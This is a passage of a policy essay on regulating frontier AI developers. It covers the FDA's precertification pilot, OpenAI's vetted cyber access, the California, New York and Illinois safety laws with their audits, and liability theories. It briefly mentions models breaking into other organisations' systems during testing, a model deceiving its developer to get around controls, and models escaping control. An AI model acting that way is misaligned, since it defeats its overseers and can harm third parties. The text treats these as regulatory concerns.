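Unlike all these rules, a licence can stop incompetent people before they hurt anyone. But it is only evidence of competence, and courts have sometimes treated it as weak evidence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not itself show negligence. The patient had to prove that he lacked the necessary skill or care, since a skilled person may be unlicensed. The state legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice.

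A licensing authority also has to decide what to examine. A driving examiner can watch the applicant drive for half an hour, but there is no obvious equivalent for a company that builds a new kind of software every few months.

### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made the most thorough attempt to find a way to assess a developer's competence. It usually examines a medical device before the maker can sell it. Makers of physical devices change their products every few months or years, but software developers may do so every few weeks. In July 2017, the FDA therefore began a pilot of what it called precertification, saying it would look at the developer "rather than primarily at the product".

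More than 100 companies showed interest. The agency picked nine of various sizes, also considering their records of quality and the riskiness of their products. The nine were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They agreed to host site visits and show the agency how they developed, tested and maintained their software.

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a working model for the scheme, set out five kinds of excellence that a company would have to demonstrate: product quality, patient safety, responsible clinical evaluation, cybersecurity, and a proactive culture, meaning that the company looks for problems and learns from them. Companies could use their own methods and measures, such as the number of critical defects or customer complaints, as long as these showed results.

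Under the plan, a company that did well in all five but had a limited record of delivering products could reach Level 1, and one with a proven record could reach Level 2. A company that had never sold a medical device could still qualify.

The reward was less review before launch. The agency would sort software by how serious the patient's condition was and how much the medical decision depended on the software. Software that diagnosed or treated critical conditions would need a review even if it came from a Level 2 company, while the least risky software would need none at either level. A company's competence made the most difference for moderately risky software, some of which only a Level 2 company could launch without a review.

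The agency planned to speed up any reviews that were still necessary. Reviewers would skip documents about the company's general software practices, which the appraisal would already have covered. They would focus on the product's clinical performance, specific hazards and security threats, and might watch a demonstration or inspect test logs by screen sharing.

Certification would not have been permanent. Repeated problems with patients or products, a merger, a major restructuring or a move into a new field of medicine could lead to a new appraisal. The agency evidently thought that a company could be competent at some kinds of work but not others, and that it could lose that competence.

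In an early test in 2019, the agency reviewed applications it had already decided to see whether a company appraisal could replace some of the paperwork. Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA* reported the agency's conclusion that appraising a company could be enough to let its software onto the market. The article also cited a critic who doubted that the agency had shown the scheme met its own requirements and asked whether it gave some companies an unfair advantage.

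The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), was more cautious. It concluded that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. It still thought appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews and shorten the rest.

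The report also describes how hard the appraisals were to use. The agency collected 250 possible indicators and measures of performance and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. But it had not set its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support decisions. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was certified, or with a detailed report that they could check against the device, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered.

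The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot ended mainly because the agency lacked the legal power to run the scheme. The agency limited the pilot to nine companies because federal law requires special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. It could use the new approach only for certain novel devices, of which there were few, and any special requirements it set for one of them would also have applied to later devices of the same type from companies outside the pilot. It also could not require the nine companies to supply extra information. They did so voluntarily, but in forms that were hard to compare. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early on that the agency did not have the authority and who felt vindicated.

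The pilot therefore does not prove that certifying developers is a bad idea, because the agency never precertified anyone and did not find out whether companies with better appraisals made safer devices. But the agency had five years, nine cooperative companies and established international standards for medical software, which is much more than an AI regulator would start with, and it still could not say when a good company's product needed no separate check.

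### Vetting the customer

AI companies have begun to vet the people who use their most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced such a scheme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company described as its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so OpenAI wanted to give defenders more help without giving the same help to everyone.

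OpenAI later added more tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for additional cyber capabilities. The company now calls the scheme Daybreak Access, and an OpenAI help page describes two tiers, Blue and Red.

Most of the published checks verify identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show a government ID and pass the kind of identity check that banks use. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a physical security key or similar hardware, or return to ordinary access. The hardware requirement makes it harder for a thief to use a vetted person's account.

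Organisations applying to the scheme are also asked how they intend to use the model, and the accompanying terms allow only "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". A customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and is responsible for everything they do with it. A separate version for governments is limited to defensive work on an approved government mission, and contractors may use it only to support that work.

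Skill has little visible role in the scheme. The form has headings for the organisation, its contact person, its relationship with OpenAI and its professional use of the model, but none for staff training or the quality of the test environment. A reviewer might learn something about skill from the description of the work, but OpenAI calls the scheme an "identity and trust-based framework", which seems accurate.

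That is a sensible choice if the worry is misuse. A skilled criminal is more dangerous than a clumsy one, so a test of hacking skill would admit the more dangerous criminals. OpenAI claims only that its checks will reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards, not that they will stop all misuse.

Checks on identity and purpose are much less useful for preventing accidents. The laboratory with the worm test would pass them easily, since it is a real organisation with a legitimate reason to do the work. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to attack live systems without permission, but do not specify how customers must contain what they build. An honest security firm with a badly isolated network could get access and let a worm escape by mistake.

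Explosives law in the United States covers both background and skill. Buyers need a federal licence or permit, which depends largely on a background check, and many states also require the person in charge of a blast to pass an examination. A similar arrangement for AI would keep the identity check and also test whether customers can contain work that could escape.

OpenAI's terms also require a customer who breaks them to reimburse the company if an outsider wins damages from it as a result. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This resembles the indemnity that a building owner can claim from a careless contractor. The outsider can still sue OpenAI, because she never agreed to the terms.

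OpenAI still bases its vetting on the danger of the task. It vets people as one of its special precautions against the serious damage that certain functions of its models could do, and it does not ask for a passport for ordinary tasks such as summarising a meeting.

### The case for relying on competence

The best argument for relying on competence is that the same task can be safe when one developer does it and reckless when another does. Suppose an experienced security team runs the worm test on machines with no outside connection, while somebody watches and can cut the power, and a student runs the same test on a laptop connected to a university network. A rule triggered by the task treats them alike. It may put the team through months of paperwork to prevent an accident that was already very unlikely, which could discourage research that helps everyone else defend against worms.

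Skilled developers also know about risks that rule-writers don't. The engineers who train a model are usually the first to notice when it behaves strangely, and they may know how to deal with it long before a legislature does. A detailed rule can make things worse by forcing them to spend time on an outdated precaution. The Alaskan judges reasoned similarly when they refused to have an uninformed hirer choose a roofer's safety equipment.

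These are strong reasons to let experts decide how to meet an obligation, but weaker reasons to exempt them from it. A law could require anyone testing a worm to show that it cannot escape, and let them choose the method. The security team could probably show this quickly because it has already done the work, while the student would have to stop.

An exemption for competent developers would require somebody to decide in advance who qualifies. If the developer decides, the rule will favour overconfident companies. If a regulator decides, it needs a way to measure competence that it can defend to the companies it turns down.

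The most capable laboratories also attempt the most dangerous tests, just as the best surgeons often get the hardest operations. A rule that relaxed precautions for skilled companies would therefore relax them where much of the danger is.

### Whether anyone can measure it

Outside groups already grade AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, which also drafted the strict liability law for American states, covered seven companies in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Its staff gathered public documents and questionnaire answers, and a panel of outside experts used them to grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI had caught up with it by the December 2025 edition.

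Also in July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published its own ratings of how well the companies manage risk. Like the institute, it ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas the institute gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. The agreement on the top two suggests that both groups were measuring real differences between the companies. The disagreement lower down would be a serious problem if a legal exemption depended on a company's grade, because whether a company passed could depend on who graded it.

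Both groups had to rely heavily on what companies publish, which is reasonable evidence of openness but poor evidence of whether engineers can build a secure test environment. In its pilot, the FDA learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked than from the written procedures alone. It had access to the staff who ran those processes, which outside graders of AI companies mostly lack. If good grades brought legal advantages, companies would also have a reason to write impressive policies whether or not they followed them.

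Grades also go out of date. The December 2025 grades predate GPT-5.3-Codex and the vetting scheme that came with it. An AI company can acquire a new dangerous capability with a single training run. Under the FDA's plan, a similar change, such as a move into a new clinical field, could have prompted a new appraisal.

Accident records are also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades, are also the two whose models broke into other organisations' systems during testing in 2026. Their grades may have been too generous, or they may run more risky tests than their rivals, or be more willing to report failures. To tell these explanations apart, a regulator would need to know how many such tests every company had run, including those that ended without incident.

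Competence at a particular task is easier to measure than the competence of a whole company. Before the laboratory runs its worm test, an independent team could spend a week trying to break out of the test environment using a harmless program. If the team succeeds, the laboratory is not ready to run the test, whatever its grade. If the team fails, that is better evidence about this test than a company-wide rating, though a capable model might still find a way out that the team missed. But the regulator would first have to decide which tasks are dangerous enough to require a week of testing.

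## Regulating large developers whatever they build

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that a law on frontier AI apply to any company that spends enough on developing general-purpose AI. The law could then cover everything risky the company does in the course of that work, and the regulator would not have to decide which tasks or models are dangerous.

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The work must aim at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a bank that spent that much on fraud detection software would not be covered. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computation. They estimate that between five and ten American firms are at the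 frontier.

The law uses spending more as a stand-in for danger than as a test of competence, because at present only rich companies can afford to train the most capable models. If two companies each spend $1.2 billion, the law covers both, even if one has the best security engineers in the industry and the other has hardly any. A spotless record would not exempt either company.

Competence matters later, in what a covered company has to show. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. The lightest would make companies disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a risk management plan, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with licences, constant inspections, security clearances for staff and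 formal training for operators.

### Why start with the company

Some of the dangers that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan come from how a developer runs itself rather than from any task or model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. Neither a list of high-risk uses nor a rule about what a model can do would cover these dangers.

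They compare AI companies with banks, which American law regulates largely as firms, and contrast both with drug makers, whose products regulators approve one at a time. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. The comparison with banks suits a developer that runs its model on its own computers and can change it at any time. Published weights are more like drugs, since the developer can no longer alter the copies that other people have downloaded.

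Their second reason is that compute thresholds become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed any fixed threshold, while small but capable models such as o1-mini can stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then using it to train a second model below the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether the first model's obligations also apply to the second. If states decided differently, the same model could be subject to the law in one state but not in another.

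Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a dollar threshold would also become outdated. They expect it to need changing less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, and because legislators who know little about AI can still follow a company's spending. That seems right, although a company can also try to hide its spending by spreading it among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat such groups as one firm, and this kind of evasion would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier.

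Their most interesting argument is that a law triggered by a dangerous ability would discourage developers from testing for it. Suppose a law applied only to developers whose models can write a self-spreading worm. A laboratory that tested for this ability and found it would take on expensive duties, while one that never ran the test could truthfully report that it knew of no such ability. The public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models, so a law that discouraged testing would leave everyone knowing less. A spending trigger avoids this problem because the law already applies to the company before it tests anything.

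Under a spending trigger, a company can't escape coverage by not looking for dangerous abilities. But a covered company that finds one will normally have to respond, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release, and that costs money too. Companies will therefore still be tempted not to look unless the law also requires the tests and somebody checks that they took place. A spending trigger makes this easier because the regulator already knows which companies to ask. The incentive argument therefore supports combining the trigger with compulsory testing.

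### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws of this kind: California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

All three combine a threshold for the model with one for the company. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would call this a sensible intermediate step. But it still has the weaknesses of a compute threshold, and revenue is a worse choice than spending because a new laboratory that had raised several billion dollars and sold nothing could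 train the most dangerous model in the world without counting as large.

The three laws share most of their content. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and regularly send the state their assessments of the risks from using such models internally. The laws also forbid materially false statements about these risks and protect employees who report them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the main differences, as does Wilson Sonsini.

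| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No express bar | Expressly barred | Expressly barred |

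Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will, in a single incident, contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

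This approach has one clear advantage over the European Act in the case of the laboratory's worm test. A Commission official accepted that the European rules do not apply during testing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, however, expressly requires a large developer's framework to cover the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, so the laboratory would have to consider containment before the worm existed.

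The duty to report is narrower than it looks. The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

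The laboratory would almost certainly have to report the escaped worm if it caused $2 billion of damage, but probably not if it caused $500 million of damage and injured nobody, unless the model had also deceived the laboratory. A regulator would presumably want reports of smaller accidents to help it prevent larger ones.

The bill also requires a release report only when a model is new or substantially modified, and it lets the developer decide, under its own framework, which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresaw that this would be hard to decide, since companies often make models by adjusting or combining older ones. They would have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in any of its systems, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to add a serious risk. These reports would be due whether or not a model counted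 as new.

### The annual audit in Illinois

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law and to assess its internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

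The Illinois law comes closest to testing competence in its audit requirement, which tests the auditor's competence as well as the developer's. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that, while the bill was in committee, a critic complained that he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. The legislature responded with amendments. Under the bill's text, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

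TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The objection has some force, because financial auditors can check company accounts against detailed rules developed over decades of debate, and nothing similar exists for the safety of a frontier model. But in the Illinois audit, the auditor mostly checks whether a company followed its own framework, which is much easier to judge than whether the company is safe.

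The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The law may have more effect through publicity and its reach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them.

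### What an audit is worth in California

California doesn't require audits, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must write the application requirements and selection criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The companies may pay for the assessments at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome.

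The state therefore vouches for the auditor's competence, not the developer's. The law requires the agency to publish a statement that it does not recommend or endorse any AI system. No one has to hire one of these organisations before developing or using AI in California, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

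A developer that does volunteer for an audit gets little legal protection. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A court can count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer negligent. Failing to meet one of the standards also does not by itself make anyone liable.

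An early version of the bill would have given developers much more legal protection. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, the central issue in a negligence trial, unless the victim proved otherwise.

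Dropping the presumption was probably wise. The FDA's pilot had already shown how hard it is to judge a software company's products reliably by appraising the company, and people harmed by AI rarely have the evidence to overcome a presumption. But careful developers now have less reason to volunteer. A developer might even worry that an audit which found faults would help the other side in court.

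The second law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more generally. It covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

Registration involves no examination. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and an account of its procedures and standards. The rules for each audit are stricter. The audit team must collectively have the necessary knowledge and skill, and its members cannot negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The auditor cannot assess a system that it helped to design, or assign anyone who had an important role in the matter at the company during the previous twelve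 months. Its report must describe anything it could not examine. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the rules on reports and independence. This makes sense for independence, which accountants have long experience with. An accounting licence is weaker evidence that someone can judge whether a test environment will contain a worm, although the profession's rules require accountants to be competent at the work they take on.

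California is regulating auditors of frontier developers before it has required any frontier developer to be audited. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are only a first step towards audit requirements and that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Dangerous small firms and harmless large ones

The most serious objection to triggers based on a company's size or spending is that a small firm can do something very dangerous. The small company that downloads a frontier model and trains it to write worms would escape both a spending trigger and the Future of Life Institute's draft law. The Illinois bill's definition of a frontier model includes later modifications, so someone might argue that the original training run counts towards the small company's total. Even then, the company's revenue would be too low for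 it to be required to write a framework or hire an auditor.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may one day spread well beyond the leading companies, and that entity-based regulation may not be enough if that happens. They think strict rules on owning and using powerful models might then be necessary, but they fear such rules would threaten personal liberty and doubt they would work without close cooperation between countries. They would rather spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

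Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly similarly acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

The gap also includes large companies that only deploy AI. A power company with billions in revenue could connect a bought model to its grid controls. It has not trained a frontier model, so none of the three state laws would treat it as a developer, and it spends nothing on the research that Ball and Ramakrishnan would count. This is a good reason to add other triggers alongside company spending, but not to abandon it, because the leading developers could still mishandle their secrets, staff and tests, and a rule about deployments would not cover those failures.

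The opposite complaint is that a large company bears the burden even when its work is harmless. This complaint is weaker against the state laws, which concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. A large developer that used one of its models to sort its own invoices would have to do almost nothing extra. A trigger based only on spending could be more wasteful. A company that spent $1.1 billion on models two years behind the leaders, and no more dangerous than what anyone can download, would come under the same law as the leaders. But a disclosure rule costs such a company very little compared with its budget, and a high spending threshold exempts start-ups entirely. The complaint would be more serious if a legislature imposed duties like those for nuclear plants.

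### Frameworks that the companies write themselves

The state laws require large developers to follow a safety framework, but the developers write it themselves. In Illinois, a framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and the protection of unreleased weights. The law does not specify how good any of these approaches must be. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

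It is as if the owner of the building in the tar kettle case had let the roofer choose the maximum temperature for the asphalt, made him promise to stay below it, and allowed him to raise it whenever he gave a reason. The promise has some value because the neighbours can read it and complain. But an auditor who checked only whether the roofer had kept his promise could pass him even if the limit he chose was high enough to start a fire.

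A developer can change such a framework, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks its models need, and it used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote it around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the aim was to avoid slowing development.

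There is a reasonable case for the change, but it supports a rule that binds every leading developer at once, not public reliance on promises whose strength depends on what competitors are doing. If one company stops and its rivals continue, another developer, perhaps a less careful one, will still produce the dangerous model a few months later, and the company that stopped will lose its influence over how the technology develops. An honest policy that a company will keep may also be better than an impressive one that it will abandon under pressure. Illinois's new law would permit the same change if the company published it with a justification.

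Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers "can revise their own safety commitments at will" and that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. ARI accepts that developers know the most about the technology and should have a real say in the standards, but it wants the government to write them.

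Its proposal is for a federal law. It would cover companies that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Every framework would have to meet minimum federal standards for five kinds of danger:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
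- the automation of AI research
- models that act against their developers' intentions or escape their control

The regulator would review the standards regularly but could never reduce the public's margin of safety. It could relax an old precaution if advances in safety research made it unnecessary. ARI's rule therefore depends on someone being able to measure the margin, which is hard for a kind of accident that has not happened yet.

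ARI also separates two questions that the Illinois audit partly combines: whether a company follows its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help with the first, but ARI thinks there is no healthy market of such auditors today, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Only the examiners would ever judge the second. They would test the models and also inspect the company, somewhat as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI points out that the two methods catch different failures. A test can show that a model has passed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, and an inspection can show that the company never ran the test. Using both methods is the best available answer to the worry about developers who prefer not to look for dangers in their models.

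In an emergency, senior officials could halt the development or use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like this. According to ARI, legislators are weighing many measures of their own, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that gave several departments and security agencies a larger role in handling AI risks, but Wilson Sonsini reads the order as a sign that the administration still prefers voluntary cooperation. ARI claims that the administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using criteria that the administration has not specified. If so, the companies bear the burden of strict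 regulation without knowing how to comply.

A federal law could also replace much of what Illinois has done. The state would let a developer comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules, but only if that standard addresses catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and its requirements for incident reports and independent audits are at least as strict. ARI would let federal compliance satisfy any state requirement that is equivalent or less demanding, and would still let states require more.

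## Whether taking care is enough: the moral and economic arguments

Suppose the laboratory gets everything right. Its framework is sound, its auditor finds nothing wrong, and an independent team fails to break out of the test environment. It then runs the worm test, and the worm escapes through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found and shuts down a hospital's ventilators. Some people would say the laboratory did all it owed. Others would say it owes the patients compensation, or that it had no right to expose them to the risk.

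None of them has to think the laboratory was to blame. People can owe money for something that was not their fault, and they can wrong others by exposing them to a risk even if no harm results.

### Risks that run only one way

The legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, gave a well-known argument that care is not enough. It has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.
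2. In ordinary life people impose similar risks on one another, for instance by driving or keeping dogs. These risks roughly cancel out, so nobody owes compensation for them.
3. Someone who imposes a much greater risk than he receives takes away part of other people's equal share of security.
4. If that risk injures someone, compensation stands in for the security she lost.

Fletcher calls the risk in the third step non-reciprocal. A pilot imposes a non-reciprocal risk on the people under the flight path, because their houses do not endanger the aircraft. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally unless one is careless or creates some other extra risk. Negligence is therefore the right rule for a collision in the air, and strict liability is the right rule for a crash onto a house.

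A skilled operator may still have to pay for the damage he causes. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the captain had acted prudently but still made the shipping company pay.

Fletcher does allow excuses. He would excuse a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, although the driverless cab endangered pedestrians. He would also excuse ignorance that nobody could have avoided. When a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a Utah farm into killing 230 of their young, the court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated that reaction. Not knowing about the particular flaw would not excuse the laboratory, because it had foreseen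 the general danger of an escape.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that Lior has already used Fletcher's test to argue for strict liability for AI. Trout thinks catastrophic AI risks would certainly meet that test. That seems right in the hospital's case, because its patients pose no comparable danger to the laboratory.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the economist Steven Shavell (2018) rejects the idea that strict liability suits only one-sided risks. He imagines one person in a community whose activity endangers the neighbours, and supposes that strict liability would prevent many accidents. If many people take up the same activity, each is as dangerous as the first, so the case for strict liability should apply to each of them.

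Fletcher answers that when people impose equal risks on one another, strict liability only replaces the risk of being hurt with the risk of having to pay. That is a good answer about fairness, but Shavell wants to prevent accidents, and a danger that everyone shares can still be worth reducing. The disagreement will matter more as AI use spreads. Firms whose AI agents can damage one another's systems may come to impose reciprocal risks, but a patient who runs no agents will still bear risks from other people's agents without imposing any in return.

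A more serious problem is that Fletcher compares risks but leaves out benefits. Suppose a helicopter carrying medicine to a remote village crashes onto a villager's house. The flight put the villagers at risk and they posed no comparable risk in return, but they wanted the flight and it was meant to help them. It seems odd to treat them exactly like people living under the route of a millionaire's private jet.

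### Who gains from the risk

The legal scholar Gregory Keating, in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, considers who benefits from risky activities as well as who is harmed. A business that does something risky for long enough will cause some accidents however careful it is. Under negligence, the few people hurt in those accidents bear the whole cost, while the owners and customers keep the gains. Keating thinks it would be fairer for the business to pay the victims and raise its prices slightly, so that everyone who gains from the activity bears part of its cost. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000), he argues that accident law should be more concerned with "the fair apportionment of the burdens and benefits of risky activities".

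One objection is that a public fund could spread the cost even more widely, and nobody would have to find out which developer's model did the damage. If nearly everyone benefits from AI, taxpayers are roughly the people who gain. But a tax-funded scheme would charge people who gain very little, and the most dangerous developer would contribute no more than the safest. A levy on developers that rose with the danger of their work would avoid both problems, although somebody would have to measure the danger.

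In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right cannot be absolute, because then nobody could drive or light a stove. But requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would allow a company to endanger a few people whenever others gained enough. Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

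On this view, the laboratory's skill is not enough of a defence. It would also need to show that the hospital's patients benefit from a system in which laboratories run such tests. It might succeed if laboratories share what they learn with the people who defend hospital networks and victims can count on compensation. Its case would be much weaker if it kept the results secret to help sell its next model.

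Hansson's test is hard to apply. People disagree about what makes a system fair, and almost any new technology helps some people more than others, so a strict reading could forbid much useful work. Hansson can reply that the test is for whole systems, so nobody has to work out each patient's gains and losses from each experiment. That scope makes the test a better guide for a legislature than for an engineer deciding whether to start an experiment tomorrow.

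### What a competent person answers for

The other side can draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz. In *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), he argues that people are responsible for unintended slips within their "domain of secure competence", the range of things they can rely on themselves to do if they try and nothing unusual interferes. For most adults, this includes carrying a cup of tea across a room. Someone who drops the cup has to accept responsibility, because denying it would mean admitting that she cannot reliably carry one.

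Raz was explaining responsibility for carelessness, but a defender of the laboratory could extend his idea. If people answer for failures within their secure competence, and the engineers did everything within theirs correctly, they have no failure to answer for. No competent engineer could have found the flaw that let the worm out, so requiring the laboratory to pay would hold it liable for bad luck.

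The engineers could, however, have decided not to run the test, just as a man who cannot control a tiger can decide not to buy one. The laboratory's defender may reply that people constantly start things whose outcome they cannot guarantee, such as operations and long car journeys, and that nobody could live under a rule that made them liable for every such decision. That is true, but the natural way to distinguish a car journey from buying a tiger is by how dangerous each is, and the other side already wanted to base obligations on danger.

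Raz's idea also protects frontier developers less than they might hope. Because nobody has solved the alignment problem, much of their work lies outside anyone's secure competence. A company that claims to be competent enough to decide for itself can hardly also claim that the results were beyond its control.

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré thought people were responsible for bad luck too. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), he compared acting to placing a bet. People get credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, so it is fair to hold them responsible when luck goes against them. But the bet is fair only for someone who will win more often than she loses, which requires a general ability to make decisions and carry them out.

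Competence therefore makes it fair to hold someone responsible and does not excuse them. Honoré thought that a legal duty to pay also requires a further reason, which can be fault or the special danger of the activity. A competent laboratory that runs a dangerous test would meet both of his conditions, competence and special danger, even if it had been careful.

Critics answer that nobody chooses to enter this lifelong bet, and that clumsy people may lose it repeatedly. Honoré replied that people could not claim any achievement as their own if they disowned the results whenever they were unlucky. Even if that reply doesn't satisfy clumsy people, the critics' objection is weak when applied to a company. Its directors chose to build frontier models, its investors will keep the profits if things go well, and it can shut down if the odds look bad.

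None of this makes the engineers blameworthy, and their care and competence are enough to spare them punishment or contempt. The laboratory has a weaker case for not bearing the cost. It can still make the practical argument that a negligence rule gives people a standard they can meet, whereas making them pay whatever they do seems to give them no guidance. Economists answer that this liability does guide people on something negligence leaves out.

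### How often to do a dangerous thing

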